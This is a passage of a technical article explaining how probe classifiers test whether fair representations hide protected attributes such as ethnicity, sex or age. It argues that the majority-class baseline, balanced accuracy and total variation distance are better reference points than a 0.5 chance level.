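# Testing whether fair representations hide protected attributes: probe classifiers and the majority-class baseline

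## The test and the claim it checks

A fair representation re-encodes data about people to keep the information a prediction task needs while hiding a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age band. To check that the attribute is hidden, researchers usually train a new classifier to recover it from the re-encoded data, then compare the classifier's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common group. If the classifier does no better, they generally report the attribute as hidden.

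Suppose a lender holds records on 10,000 past loan applicants. The input, X, consists of the details in each record, such as income, savings, years in the current job and postcode. The lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay, which is the task label, Y. The protected attribute, S, is ethnic group, simplified here to two groups, with 7,000 applicants in the majority and 3,000 in the minority. An encoder turns each applicant's record into a list of numbers, the representation Z, which later classifiers receive in place of X.

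Encoders are often neural networks, and so are many of the classifiers that test them. The simplest kind is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which passes its input through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and applies a nonlinear function to it, such as replacing negative values with zero. This nonlinear step lets an MLP learn a curved or broken boundary between two groups, while logistic regression, the standard simple classifier, can only learn a flat one. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tests whether patients' recorded race is recoverable from vectors exported by a language model. It uses an MLP with 128 hidden units as well as logistic regression because the simpler classifier might miss a nonlinear pattern.

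Deleting the column that records S may not hide it, because other columns can predict it. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, gives the example of postcode, which predicts ethnicity where ethnic groups live in different places. Suppose 2,500 of the lender's 10,000 applicants come from a handful of districts, and 2,000 of those 2,500 belong to the minority. Someone who has never seen the S column can guess "minority" for those districts and "majority" everywhere else. The guesses are right for 2,000 applicants in those districts and 6,500 elsewhere, or 85 percent overall, compared with 70 percent for always guessing "majority".

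The same trace can affect decisions. A model that learned to refuse everyone from those districts would approve 6,500 of the 7,000 majority applicants (93 percent) and 1,000 of the 3,000 minority applicants (33 percent). The difference between the two approval rates, about 0.60, is the demographic parity gap. The model would produce this gap without any access to S. An encoder that hides ethnic group therefore has to remove the traces of it in the other columns without making repayment much harder to predict.

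### Why a separate party does the encoding

Testing whether a representation hides a protected attribute becomes worthwhile when one party prepares the data and another makes the decisions. If one organisation did both, it could measure its model's approval rates directly and adjust them, and what the representation hides would matter little. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), the paper that founded the field, describes an impartial party that builds the encoder and vendors who then train any classifiers they choose on its output. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) gives a loan example in which a credit bureau prepares the data, a bank decides, and a government authority oversees the use of the data.

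The bank may not be well-meaning. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, distinguish an indifferent vendor, who only wants accurate predictions, from an adversarial one, who wants to discriminate. An encoder that limits the gap between ethnic groups that an adversarial vendor can produce also limits the gap from an indifferent one, because the indifferent vendor will not produce a wider gap than the widest one possible from the same data.

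Cerrato and colleagues think this division of labour is the one advantage still unique to fair representations. For a single high-stakes decision system, they would currently prefer better-understood methods, partly because the numbers in Z are hard to interpret. They also note that adjusting a finished model's outputs is provably optimal where it is acceptable to use S at the moment of decision. If they are right, the case for fair representations depends heavily on Z hiding S from people whom the encoding party does not control.

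In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a current medical version of this arrangement, in which hospitals share embeddings of chest X-rays instead of the images. The embeddings are vectors that a large pretrained model computes from the images. The authorised task is to detect a collapsed lung. The attribute to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, since that reveals invasive treatment beyond the diagnosis. The attacker could be a participating hospital that knows the answer for its own patients, trains a classifier on them, and applies it to everyone else's embeddings. A probe is a classifier that a tester trains on finished representations to predict S, in order to simulate this kind of attack.

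What does the encoding party gain if it succeeds completely? Full concealment means that Z and S are statistically independent: knowing an applicant's Z does not change the probability of either ethnic group. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) makes this independence its definition of a fair representation. Now let d be any rule that approves or refuses an applicant from Z alone, and let A be the set of representations that d approves. Then

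P(d(Z) = approve | S = majority) = P(Z ∈ A | S = majority) = P(Z ∈ A)

P(d(Z) = approve | S = minority) = P(Z ∈ A | S = minority) = P(Z ∈ A)

The second equality in each line is independence. Both groups have the same approval rate, so the demographic parity gap is zero.

The proof doesn't depend on how the bank chose d, so the result holds even if the bank is trying to discriminate. It also holds for lotteries, provided the draw doesn't depend on S. The proof does require the bank to decide from Z alone, so it no longer applies if the bank adds postcode back as an input alongside Z.

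### How encoders hide the attribute

Zemel and colleagues used a form of clustering. Their encoder learns a set of prototype applicants and describes each real applicant by a list of probabilities, one per prototype, with higher probabilities for the prototypes the applicant resembles. Training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities: the difference between the two groups' average probabilities for each prototype, the error in reconstructing X, and the error in predicting Y. Most later encoders belong to one of four families, and many methods combine families.

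In adversarial training, one network, the adversary, learns to predict S from Z, while another, the encoder, learns to make that prediction fail and keep Y predictable. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain a common way to do this, gradient reversal, in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the correction that would make the adversary more accurate before passing it to the encoder. It also multiplies the correction by a number that sets how much accuracy on Y to trade for hiding S. The method is still in use, for example in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which applies it to a general-purpose model for tables of data.

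An autoencoder uses one network, the encoder, to compress the input X into a representation Z, and another, the decoder, to rebuild X from Z. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution, and Z is drawn at random from it. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) starts from a model in which Z and the protected attribute S are independent. It also gives S to the decoder separately, so that Z can contain less information about S.

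That starting assumption does not guarantee independence after training, especially when S and Y are correlated. Louizos and colleagues therefore add a penalty from the third family, distribution matching. These methods measure the distance between the two groups' representations and train the model to reduce it. The usual measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the groups' averages on a very large set of functions of Z. With a suitable choice of functions and unlimited data, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

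The fourth family edits the embeddings a model has already produced, without changing the model. LEACE, a widely used method described by He and colleagues, makes the smallest linear change (in average squared distance) that gives both groups the same mean embedding. This prevents linear predictors from recovering S on the data used to fit the edit, but an MLP may still recover it. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) also try to remove nonlinear traces of S, using a sequence of small encoders that each lower a measure of dependence between Z and S.

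### How predicting the attribute became the check

Researchers have tested fair representations by predicting S from them since fair representations were introduced. Zemel and colleagues trained a linear predictor of S on their prototype probabilities, and another on all the raw columns except S itself. They did this for three datasets: credit ratings of 1,000 German bank customers, incomes of 45,222 people in US census data (the "Adult" dataset, which nearly everyone in this field uses), and hospital records. In every case, accuracy was much closer to 0.5 with the prototype probabilities than with the raw columns. They took 0.5 as the floor because it corresponds to random guessing, rather than using the share of the larger group. They acknowledged that the result was specific to their way of predicting S, so they also examined the prototypes directly. On Adult, the two groups' probabilities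 of being mapped to any given prototype differed by at most 0.0027.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, brought adversarial training to the problem, adding a second classifier, the adversary, that predicts S from Z. The adversary is part of training, though it is easy to confuse with a probe. It and the encoder update in turns, and Edwards and Storkey say it is unrealistic to expect the adversary to reach its best possible performance at each turn. They also tried holding back its updates when its accuracy passed a threshold such as 90 percent, because an adversary that is too good leaves the encoder with little to learn from. They judged the result by the accuracy and demographic parity gap of the predictions of Y, not by the adversary's score or a later probe.

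After training, the tester freezes the encoder so that it can no longer adapt, uses it to compute Z for a set of people, and trains a new classifier, the probe, from scratch to predict S from Z. This test is harder to pass than the adversary's because the encoder may have learned only to defeat the particular adversary it trained against. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) reports cases in which a later classifier with the same architecture as the adversary could still predict S. An adversary's low accuracy at the end of training is therefore poor evidence that Z hides S.

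Louizos and colleagues ran the check in nearly its modern form. They trained a new logistic regression and a new random forest (a nonlinear method that combines many decision trees) on Z, and compared both with chance accuracy for the dataset. On Adult, the random forest detected information about S in the representations from Zemel and colleagues' method. Louizos and colleagues point to a weakness in that method's penalty, which equalises only averages. If one group's probability for a prototype is always 0 or 1 and the other group's is in between, the averages can be equal while the individual values reveal the group.

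In 2018, Madras and colleagues trained a separate MLP to predict whether patients in a health-insurance dataset were above or below 70 years old. It scored 0.761 on their representations and between 0.784 and 0.787 on four alternatives. They noted that predicting the same age group for everyone would score about 0.74. Their encoder gave the lowest score of the five, but it was still above that baseline, so on these numbers the encoder had not hidden age.

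Other papers did report accuracy at the majority-class baseline, and concluded that the protected attribute was hidden. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (2019) describes its model as "completely invariant" to the protected attribute on Adult because accuracy in predicting the attribute equals the larger group's share of the population, 0.67. The matching figure on the German credit data is 0.80. *Privacy-aware Early Detection of COVID-19 through Adversarial Training* (2022) defines a model as private if an attacker with access to its encoder cannot beat a majority-class baseline. *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (2018) also treats accuracy near that baseline as a sign of privacy, but adds that one attacker's failure is not enough evidence that a representation would withstand others.

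Researchers have kept using this test through several generations of encoders. *FairSplit* (2026) freezes its trained model and fits linear and MLP probes. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) edit embeddings of short biographies to hide gender and keep profession. They train classifiers for both on the edited vectors and treat chance accuracy on gender as the ideal. They describe a score of around 56 percent as approximately chance.

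All these results depend on an inference from a probe's score to a property of Z. The reverse inference, from the property to the score, is safe. If Z is independent of S, no probe, however powerful, can be expected to beat the majority-class baseline, because Z gives it no information about S and its best policy is to name the larger group every time. For the lender, that baseline is 70 percent. The claim under test is that if a probe trained on the lender's representations scores only 70 percent on applicants it has not seen, then Z hides their ethnic group.

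## Why the majority-class share is the reference point

If Z fully conceals group membership, each of the lender's applicants has a 70 percent chance of belonging to the majority, whatever their Z. The best probe therefore predicts "majority" for everyone.

The argument works for any number of groups. Write π_s for P(S = s), the share of group s, and let g be any rule that turns Z into a predicted group. Then

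P(g(Z) = S) = E[P(S = g(Z) | Z)] = E[π_g(Z)] ≤ max_s π_s

The first step averages the rule's chance of being right over all values of Z. The second step replaces each group's probability given Z with its overall share π, which independence allows. The last step holds because an average of shares can't exceed the largest share. A rule that always predicts the largest group reaches that limit, and its score is the majority-class baseline.

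### The best possible accuracy when Z leaks

If Z is not independent of S, the probability of each group varies with Z. The best rule then predicts whichever group is most probable at the value of Z in front of it. Its accuracy is

A* = E[max_s P(S = s | Z)]

Suppose Z keeps only whether an applicant lives in one of the lender's few mostly minority districts. A quarter of applicants live there, and 80 percent of them belong to the minority. Of the other applicants, 86.7 percent belong to the majority. So A* = 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.867 = 0.85, the same score as the earlier guesses from postcode.

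A* can never fall below the baseline, because an attacker can always ignore Z and guess the largest group, m. At every value of Z, the largest of the group probabilities is at least P(S = m | Z), and the average of P(S = m | Z) over all values of Z is π_m.

Security researchers use the same two quantities to measure how much a system's output, such as the time a chip takes to respond, reveals about a secret. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, write them as the smallest possible error for an adversary who sees the output and the error of an adversary who knows only how common each secret is and always names the most common one. *Information Leakage Games* (2017) gives a general condition for this kind of leakage never to be negative: the measure of the attacker's success must be a convex function of the probabilities. The largest probability is convex because averaging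 two sets of probabilities never gives a larger maximum than averaging their maxima.

An actual probe can still score below the baseline, because it may be worse than the best rule. In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018), always guessing the majority class on the German credit data would have scored 0.725. Probes scored 0.717 on representations from the variational fair autoencoder and 0.698 on those from the paper's own method. The paper marks lower scores as better, but below 0.725 that ordering means little. The most likely explanation is that the probes had fitted accidental patterns in a dataset of only 1,000 people. *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* (2022) sets the target as accuracy close to or below the majority share, which is a reasonable pass mark as long as nobody ranks encoders by how far below it their probes score.

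### Coin flips and proportional guessing

Besides the majority-class share, possible reference points include 0.5, the expected accuracy of a coin flip between two groups, and the accuracy of proportional guessing, which predicts each group as often as it occurs. If Z hides S completely, a probe that assigns a fraction q_s of people to each group s has an expected accuracy equal to the sum of q_s × π_s over the groups. This formula covers the coin flip, proportional guessing and the constant guess.

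With shares of 0.76 and 0.24, proportional guessing scores 0.76² + 0.24² = 0.635. The table adds a case with three groups.

| Way of guessing | Shares 0.76 and 0.24 | Shares 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each group equally often | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Each group in proportion to its share | 0.635 | 0.38 |
| Always the largest group | 0.76 | 0.50 |

A trained probe ends up in or near the bottom row because training rewards correct predictions. Even if the probe finds nothing useful in Z, it learns from its training labels that one group is more common. On the two-group data, it would then score 0.76 with no leakage. A tester who compared this score with 0.5 would wrongly report a leak of 26 percentage points, and one who compared it with proportional guessing would wrongly report a leak of 12.5 points. Proportional guessing matches the constant guess only when all groups are the same size.

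Suppose that in the three-group case Z identifies members of the smallest group perfectly and reveals nothing else about group membership. The best probe classifies all of that group correctly (0.20 of the population) and predicts the largest group for everyone else, which is right for another 0.50. Its accuracy is 0.70, against a baseline of 0.50.

A reference of 0.5 is right for balanced accuracy but should not be carried over to plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates of the groups. With two groups, a constant guess gets one entirely right and the other entirely wrong, so it scores 50 percent whatever the group sizes. *FairSplit* reports balanced accuracy for a method that splits an embedding into two parts and tries to keep S out of one of them. On features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, linear probes of that part scored between 50 and 64 percent.

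### Whose shares count

The baseline is the score that always guessing the majority class would get on the same people used to test the probe. Copying the figure from another paper is risky, even if that paper uses the same dataset. The German credit data had a majority share of 0.725 in the example above, but the paper on unified adversarial invariance used 0.80.

Papers differ on which attribute is protected in the same dataset. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* takes age as the protected attribute for the German data and sex for Adult. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017), an early paper to use the majority share as its target, describes the protected attribute as sex for German and age for Adult. Both follow the data preparation of Zemel and colleagues. It is safest to count the sensitive labels in the test set.

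The baseline depends on the group shares in the data used to score the probe, which can differ from those in the training data. Suppose the tester trains a probe on the lender's 10,000 past applicants and scores it on applicants at a branch where the lender's majority group makes up only 40 percent. If Z hides ethnic group in both places, the probe learns to predict the lender's majority group for everyone and is right for 40 percent of the branch's applicants. The baseline at the branch is 0.60, the share of the branch's larger group. A probe that scored 0.65 there would reveal leakage, even though 0.65 is below the training data's baseline of 0.70.

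At a branch where the same group makes up 80 percent, the mistake is reversed. A probe that found nothing would score 0.80, and a tester who compared this with the training share would report a leak that doesn't exist.

Some testers balance the training data so that half of it comes from each group. If the probe then learns nothing from Z, neither group is a better guess, and how often it predicts each one depends on accidents of training. On the lender's usual 70/30 mix, its expected accuracy could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70. A probe trained on balanced data can also score below the baseline when Z does leak the protected attribute, so low plain accuracy is weak evidence that Z hides it.

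How to interpret a probe's accuracy depends on the majority-class share in the test set, as an experiment in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* shows. The experiment uses photographs of 38 people's faces under five lighting conditions, and the representation is meant to hide the lighting. The 190 training photographs include each person under each condition, so each condition has a share of 0.20. On the other 1,096 photographs, accuracy in predicting the lighting was 0.96 from the raw images and 0.57 from the representation. The results table doesn't include the majority share for those 1,096 photographs, so 0.57 could be nearly three times the baseline, if the conditions are about equally common, or equal to the baseline, if one condition accounts for 57 percent of the photographs.

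### The probe as a two-sample test

The underlying problem is two-sample testing, which means deciding whether two distributions are the same, given a sample from each. For a fair representation, the two samples are the Z vectors of the two groups. Their distributions are the same exactly when Z is independent of S.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, studied how to run such a test with a classifier. The procedure has five steps:

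1. Label every example by the sample it came from.
2. Shuffle the examples and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Calculate how likely an accuracy at least that high would be if the two distributions were the same.

A probe of a fair representation carries out the first four steps, with S as the label.

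Lopez-Paz and Oquab assume that the two samples are the same size, so their reference point is 0.5. If the distributions are identical, the number of correct answers among n test examples behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin, and the accuracy is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). For 1,000 test examples the standard deviation is about 0.016, so an accuracy above about 0.526 would occur by chance only 5 percent of the time. A tester who uses the lender's applicants without balancing the groups has to replace 0.5 with 0.7.

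They also derive the test's power, meaning the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power is approximately

Φ((ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α is the accepted rate of false alarms. For a true accuracy of 0.52 and α = 0.05, the formula gives a power of about 35 percent with 1,000 test examples and 99 percent with 10,000. A weak leak can therefore easily escape a small test set. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out a trade-off here: a flexible classifier finds more complicated differences, but it needs more training data, which leaves less for the test.

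A small classifier is enough to detect large differences between samples. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a network with a single hidden layer of 20 units to compare machine-learning papers on different topics. With 138 to 394 test examples, it detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of topics. When both samples came from the same topic, it wrongly found a difference in 0.2 percent of trials.

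If the groups are equal in size, the converse also holds, at least in theory, so a best possible accuracy A* of 1/2 implies full concealment. A* is the average over Z of the larger of P(S = 1 | Z) and P(S = 0 | Z), which is never less than 1/2. The average can equal 1/2 only if both probabilities are 1/2 at practically every value of Z. With unequal groups, A* can equal the majority-class share even when Z reveals something about S.

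Accuracy also discards part of what the classifier has learned. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) builds a test from the classifier's estimated probabilities instead. By Bayes' rule,

P(Z | S = 1) / P(Z | S = 0) = [P(S = 1 | Z) / P(S = 0 | Z)] × (π_0 / π_1)

The left side compares how common a value of Z is in the two groups. A classifier that outputs probabilities estimates the first factor on the right, and the second factor is known from the group shares. Accuracy depends only on whether each prediction is right, so it does not change if the probabilities shift but every prediction stays the same.

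### Deka and Sutherland's experiment

In *MMD-B-Fair* (AISTATS 2023), Deka and Sutherland used two-sample testing both to train an encoder and to check it. They trained the encoder to minimise the power of an MMD test to tell the protected groups apart, while keeping people with different values of Y easy to distinguish. One version compares the protected groups as a whole, and the other compares them separately within each value of Y.

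They reasoned that if training has hidden all the information about S, later classifiers will struggle to predict it accurately. To check, they trained MLP probes on representations from both versions of MMD-B-Fair and from four earlier methods, varying how strongly each method penalised traces of S. The earlier methods were:

- LAFTR, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues
- CFAIR, which uses a separate adversary for each value of Y
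- FCRL, the method from *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, which limits the mutual information between Z and S (a measure of dependence that is zero only under full concealment)
- sIPM, which penalises a different distance between the groups' distributions.

The experiment covered three datasets, including COMPAS, which contains the criminal records of over 5,000 people in Florida, and Heritage Health, which contains insurance claims for over 60,000 patients.

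| Dataset | Protected attribute (S) | Task label (Y) | Larger group's share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | Income above $50,000 | 0.50 |
| COMPAS | Race | Reoffending within two years | 0.66 |
| Heritage Health | Age at first claim | Estimated ten-year risk of death | 0.76 |

On Adult, probes of sIPM and both versions of MMD-B-Fair stayed at 50 percent accuracy, the baseline for that test set, however strong the penalty. These three methods also gave the lowest probe accuracies on COMPAS and Heritage Health, but no method stayed at 50 percent there. Deka and Sutherland treat 50 percent as the ideal on all three datasets. That is too strict for COMPAS and Heritage Health, because a probe that learned nothing from Z and always predicted the larger group would score 66 percent on COMPAS and 76 percent on Heritage Health. Only scores above those baselines would be evidence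 of a leak.

The choice of reference makes no difference for LAFTR and FCRL, because probes recovered the protected attribute S from their representations Z with 100 percent accuracy, even under strong penalties. This is a poor result for FCRL, which was designed to limit information about S, although the FCRL paper had warned that a classifier's failure to predict S does not prove that Z hides it.

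Deka and Sutherland also used Heritage Health representations to predict five medical conditions that had played no part in training the encoders. LAFTR and FCRL had both failed the probe completely, but they led to very different demographic parity gaps between age groups. The gap was 0.48 for every condition with LAFTR. With FCRL it was between 0.01 and 0.02, although the predictions were not very accurate (54 to 69 percent).

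Adult's majority-class share is 0.50, even though about two thirds of the people in the full dataset are men. Deka and Sutherland tested whether sex and income were associated in each part of their data. The chi-squared statistic, which is zero when there is no association, was 1,177.9 in the training set and 0.0 in the test set. A random split is very unlikely to produce that difference. They do not describe how the test set was made, but one with equal numbers of high-earning men, low-earning men, high-earning women and low-earning women would produce both the zero and the share of 0.50. If the probes were trained on the training set, where men are more common, a probe that found no information about sex in Z would predict "man" for everyone and be right half the time on the test set.

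Deka and Sutherland then tried a more sensitive check on their own two versions. They trained an MMD test to separate the groups as well as it could, using a small neural network to choose which features of Z to compare. They ran the test repeatedly on 64 samples at a time and counted how often it detected a difference. They reasoned that a test may distinguish two distributions as wholes even when a classifier can place few individuals correctly. They concluded that two-sample tests "are far more sensitive measures of attribute leakage than classification accuracy". A probe could therefore score 50 percent on Adult even if another test would detect a difference between men and women.

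### Why the inference runs only one way

The reverse argument, from a baseline score to full concealment, requires a tester to prove two further steps separately.

The tester must first show that the probe is about as accurate as the best possible rule. Cherubin and colleagues point out that some methods, including certain nearest-neighbour classifiers, approach the best possible accuracy on any distribution as the training data grows. But no method guarantees how close it will get with a given amount of data.

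When the groups are unequal in size, the tester generally can't infer independence from a best possible accuracy equal to the baseline. If the larger group remains more probable at every value of Z, the best rule always predicts that group, however much the probabilities vary. Cherubin and colleagues mention a parallel from security research, where a program can carry several bits of mutual information about a secret yet give no advantage to an attacker who has a single guess.

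*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) counts a group as encoded in the representation Z if it can be decoded above chance, and equates this with Z and the protected attribute S being dependent. The two conditions agree for the best possible classifier when there are two groups and performance is measured by balanced accuracy. But if plain accuracy is used and the groups differ in size, Z and S can be dependent even when no classifier beats the majority-class share.

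Even a valid proof of concealment would not show that Z is useful. An encoder that gives every applicant the same Z hides ethnic group perfectly, but it also removes all information about repayment. Deka and Sutherland came close to this when they trained an encoder to minimise the MMD between groups directly, without the term that keeps people with different Y distinguishable. The representations were perfectly fair, but predictions of Y were no better than random.

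For this reason, testers usually train a second classifier to predict Y from the same frozen Z. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* does this using AUROC, for which chance is 0.5. At a penalty strength of 25, the AUROC for the protected attribute was 0.542, compared with 0.746 for the original model's embeddings. At a much weaker penalty of 0.7, the AUROC for Y fell only from 0.834 to 0.805, so the two results describe different representations.

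## How an uneven class split hides leakage

With unequal groups, accuracy at the majority-class baseline can hide a large leak as well as a small one. No classifier, however strong, can beat the baseline if the largest group, m, stays at least as likely as any other group at every value of Z:

P(S = m | Z = z) ≥ P(S = s | Z = z) for every group s and every value z

For two groups, Bayes' rule turns this condition into a limit on how much more common a value of Z can be in the minority than in the majority. If π is the minority's share, the limit is

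P(z | minority) / P(z | majority) ≤ (1 − π) / π

For a minority of 10 percent, the right side is 9, so a value of Z can be up to nine times as common among minority members as among majority members without affecting the best accuracy. For the lender's 30 percent minority, the limit is 2.3. For equal groups it is 1, so any leak raises the best accuracy.

### A minority of 10 percent

Suppose a second lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 belong to a minority. For simplicity, let Z be a single number that is 1 for 80 percent of the minority and 10 percent of the majority, and 0 for everyone else.

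| | Minority | Majority | Minority's share of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 800 | 900 | 47 percent |
| Z = 0 | 200 | 8,100 | 2.4 percent |

An applicant with Z = 1 is about 20 times as likely to belong to the minority as one with Z = 0, but is still slightly more likely to belong to the majority. The most accurate rule therefore predicts "majority" for everyone and is correct for 9,000 applicants, or 90 percent. A probe that predicted "minority" at Z = 1 and "majority" at Z = 0 would be correct for only 8,900, or 89 percent, so it would score below the baseline even though it uses the leaked information.

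A bank could easily use this representation to discriminate. If it approved everyone with Z = 1, it would approve 80 percent of the minority and 10 percent of the majority, a demographic parity gap of 0.70. If it approved everyone with Z = 0 instead, it would approve 20 percent of the minority and 90 percent of the majority, a gap of the same size in the other direction.

Now suppose that the encoder is the same but each group has 5,000 applicants. Z equals 1 for 4,000 minority members and 500 majority members, so an applicant with Z = 1 is much more likely to belong to the minority. The best rule predicts "minority" when Z = 1 and "majority" when Z = 0, and it is right for 8,500 of the 10,000 applicants.

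| | Minority is 10 percent | Groups are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-class baseline | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Best possible accuracy | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Best possible balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Uncertainty about S before seeing Z (bits) | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Information that Z gives about S (bits) | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Parity gap from approving Z = 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The encoder treats each group the same way in both columns, and the bank can do the same harm. But the leak measured by accuracy is 35 percentage points in one column and zero in the other.

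### Three measures that still respond

For two groups, balanced accuracy is

½ [P(predict minority | minority) + P(predict majority | majority)]

In the example, the rule that predicts "minority" at Z = 1 has success rates of 0.8 and 0.9, so its balanced accuracy is 0.85.

Balanced accuracy can still miss leakage if the probe keeps the usual cut-off, predicting "minority" only when the estimated probability exceeds 0.5. The highest probability in the example is 0.47, so even a probe that estimates every probability correctly would predict "majority" for everyone and have a balanced accuracy of 0.5. *Provably Fair Representations* shows that the right cut-off is the minority's share of the population, which is 0.10 here. By Bayes' rule, the minority's probability at a value of Z exceeds its overall share exactly when that value is more common in the minority than in the majority.

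In *DIKAIOS*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) studied attackers who see only a model's predictions of Y and try to infer race or sex from them. Earlier attacks used a cut-off of 0.5, which can make an attack look close to random guessing when the groups differ in size. Aalmoes and colleagues instead chose the cut-off using separate data for which the attacker knows the sensitive labels. Their best attack outperformed earlier ones by up to 20 percent on average across five datasets.

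AUROC, which needs no cut-off, is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. In the example, the minority member has the higher Z with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the two tie with probability 0.26, so AUROC is 0.72 + 0.26/2 = 0.85.

AUROC can miss a difference between groups when neither group scores consistently higher. Suppose a probe gives half of the minority a score of −1, the other half a score of +1, and everyone in the majority a score of 0. AUROC is 0.5, because a minority member ranks above a majority member exactly half the time. Yet a cut-off at 0.5 would give a balanced accuracy of 0.75, and a rule that assigned both −1 and +1 to the minority would classify everyone correctly. AUROC can't miss a difference in this way if the scores rise with the true probability of belonging to the minority,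 but a probe's scores may not.

Cross-entropy gain measures how much Z improves the probe's probabilities. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe gave each person's actual group, so confident mistakes raise it the most. The gain is the cross-entropy when everyone's predicted probabilities are the overall group shares, minus the probe's cross-entropy. If the probe's probabilities are exactly right, the gain equals the mutual information between Z and S, which is 0.16 bits in the 10 percent example.

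This measure distinguishes leaks that look identical to the other two. Take two groups of equal size, and compare these encoders:

- The first sets Z = 1 for 5 percent of the minority and for nobody else.
- The second sets Z = 1 for 52.5 percent of the minority and 47.5 percent of the majority.

Balanced accuracy and AUROC are 0.525 for both encoders. But the first reveals some people's protected attribute with certainty, while the second only slightly shifts the odds for everyone. The best possible cross-entropy gain is 0.025 bits for the first and 0.002 bits for the second.

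Cross-entropy gain can miss leakage because it penalizes overconfidence. Suppose a probe in the 10 percent example gave the minority class a probability of 0.99 at Z = 1 and 0.01 at Z = 0. Its gain would be −0.27 bits, lower than that of a probe that learned nothing, although its balanced accuracy and AUROC would both be 0.85. A tester who sees a gain of zero or less should therefore check the other measures before concluding that the probe found nothing.

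### From balanced accuracy to the parity gap

Another advantage of balanced accuracy is that it is exactly related to the decisions a bank could make from Z. The two are related through the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups' distributions of Z assign to the same set of values.

Take any rule that predicts "minority" when Z falls in a set A. Its balanced accuracy is

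½ [P(Z ∈ A | minority) + 1 − P(Z ∈ A | majority)] = ½ [1 + P(Z ∈ A | minority) − P(Z ∈ A | majority)]

The best rule chooses A to make the difference on the right as large as possible. By definition, the largest possible difference is TV, so

best balanced accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

Now let A be the set of representations that a bank approves. The demographic parity gap is the absolute value of the same difference, P(Z ∈ A | minority) − P(Z ∈ A | majority), so it can't exceed TV. Lotteries don't help the bank. If it approves each value of Z with some probability between 0 and 1, the gap is widest when it always approves the values that are more common in one group and never approves the rest. Putting the two results together,

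largest possible parity gap = TV = 2 × (best balanced accuracy) − 1

In the example this is 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70, the gap from approving everyone with Z = 1.

*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) also relates total variation to the minimum balanced error, which is one minus the best balanced accuracy. It notes that balanced error equals ordinary error when the groups are equal in size. This is why plain accuracy revealed the leak in the equal-groups version of the example.

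The link also limits how large the gap can be when no classifier beats the baseline. In that case, P(Z ∈ A | majority) is at least P(Z ∈ A | minority) × π / (1 − π) for every set A, so the gap can't exceed 1 − π / (1 − π). An encoder reaches this limit if it sets Z = 1 for the whole minority and for a fraction π / (1 − π) of the majority.

| Minority's share | Majority-class baseline | Largest parity gap when no classifier beats the baseline |
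|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are worst cases, and an encoder not designed to hide leakage might leak far less. But they weaken the claim of complete invariance in the paper on unified adversarial invariance. Even with perfect probes, its scores of 0.67 on Adult and 0.80 on the German credit data would have been compatible with parity gaps of about 0.5 and 0.75.

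### The legal origin of the measure

Balanced error came into this field through US employment law. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) started from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80 percent rule, a guideline that treats a selection process as suspect if the minority's selection rate is no more than 80 percent of the majority's. They wanted to check a dataset without access to the employer's algorithm, so they proposed testing how well one could predict the protected attribute from the data.

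Plain accuracy can't be compared directly with the 80 percent rule, because the rule compares rates calculated within each group, while accuracy adds up correct answers from both groups. Balanced error, like the rule, uses rates within groups.

Suppose an employer selects a share β of the minority and breaks the 80 percent rule. It must then select at least 1.25β of the majority, so the two rates differ by at least β/4. Someone who guessed that everyone selected belonged to the majority, and everyone rejected to the minority, would have a balanced error of at most

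½ − β/8

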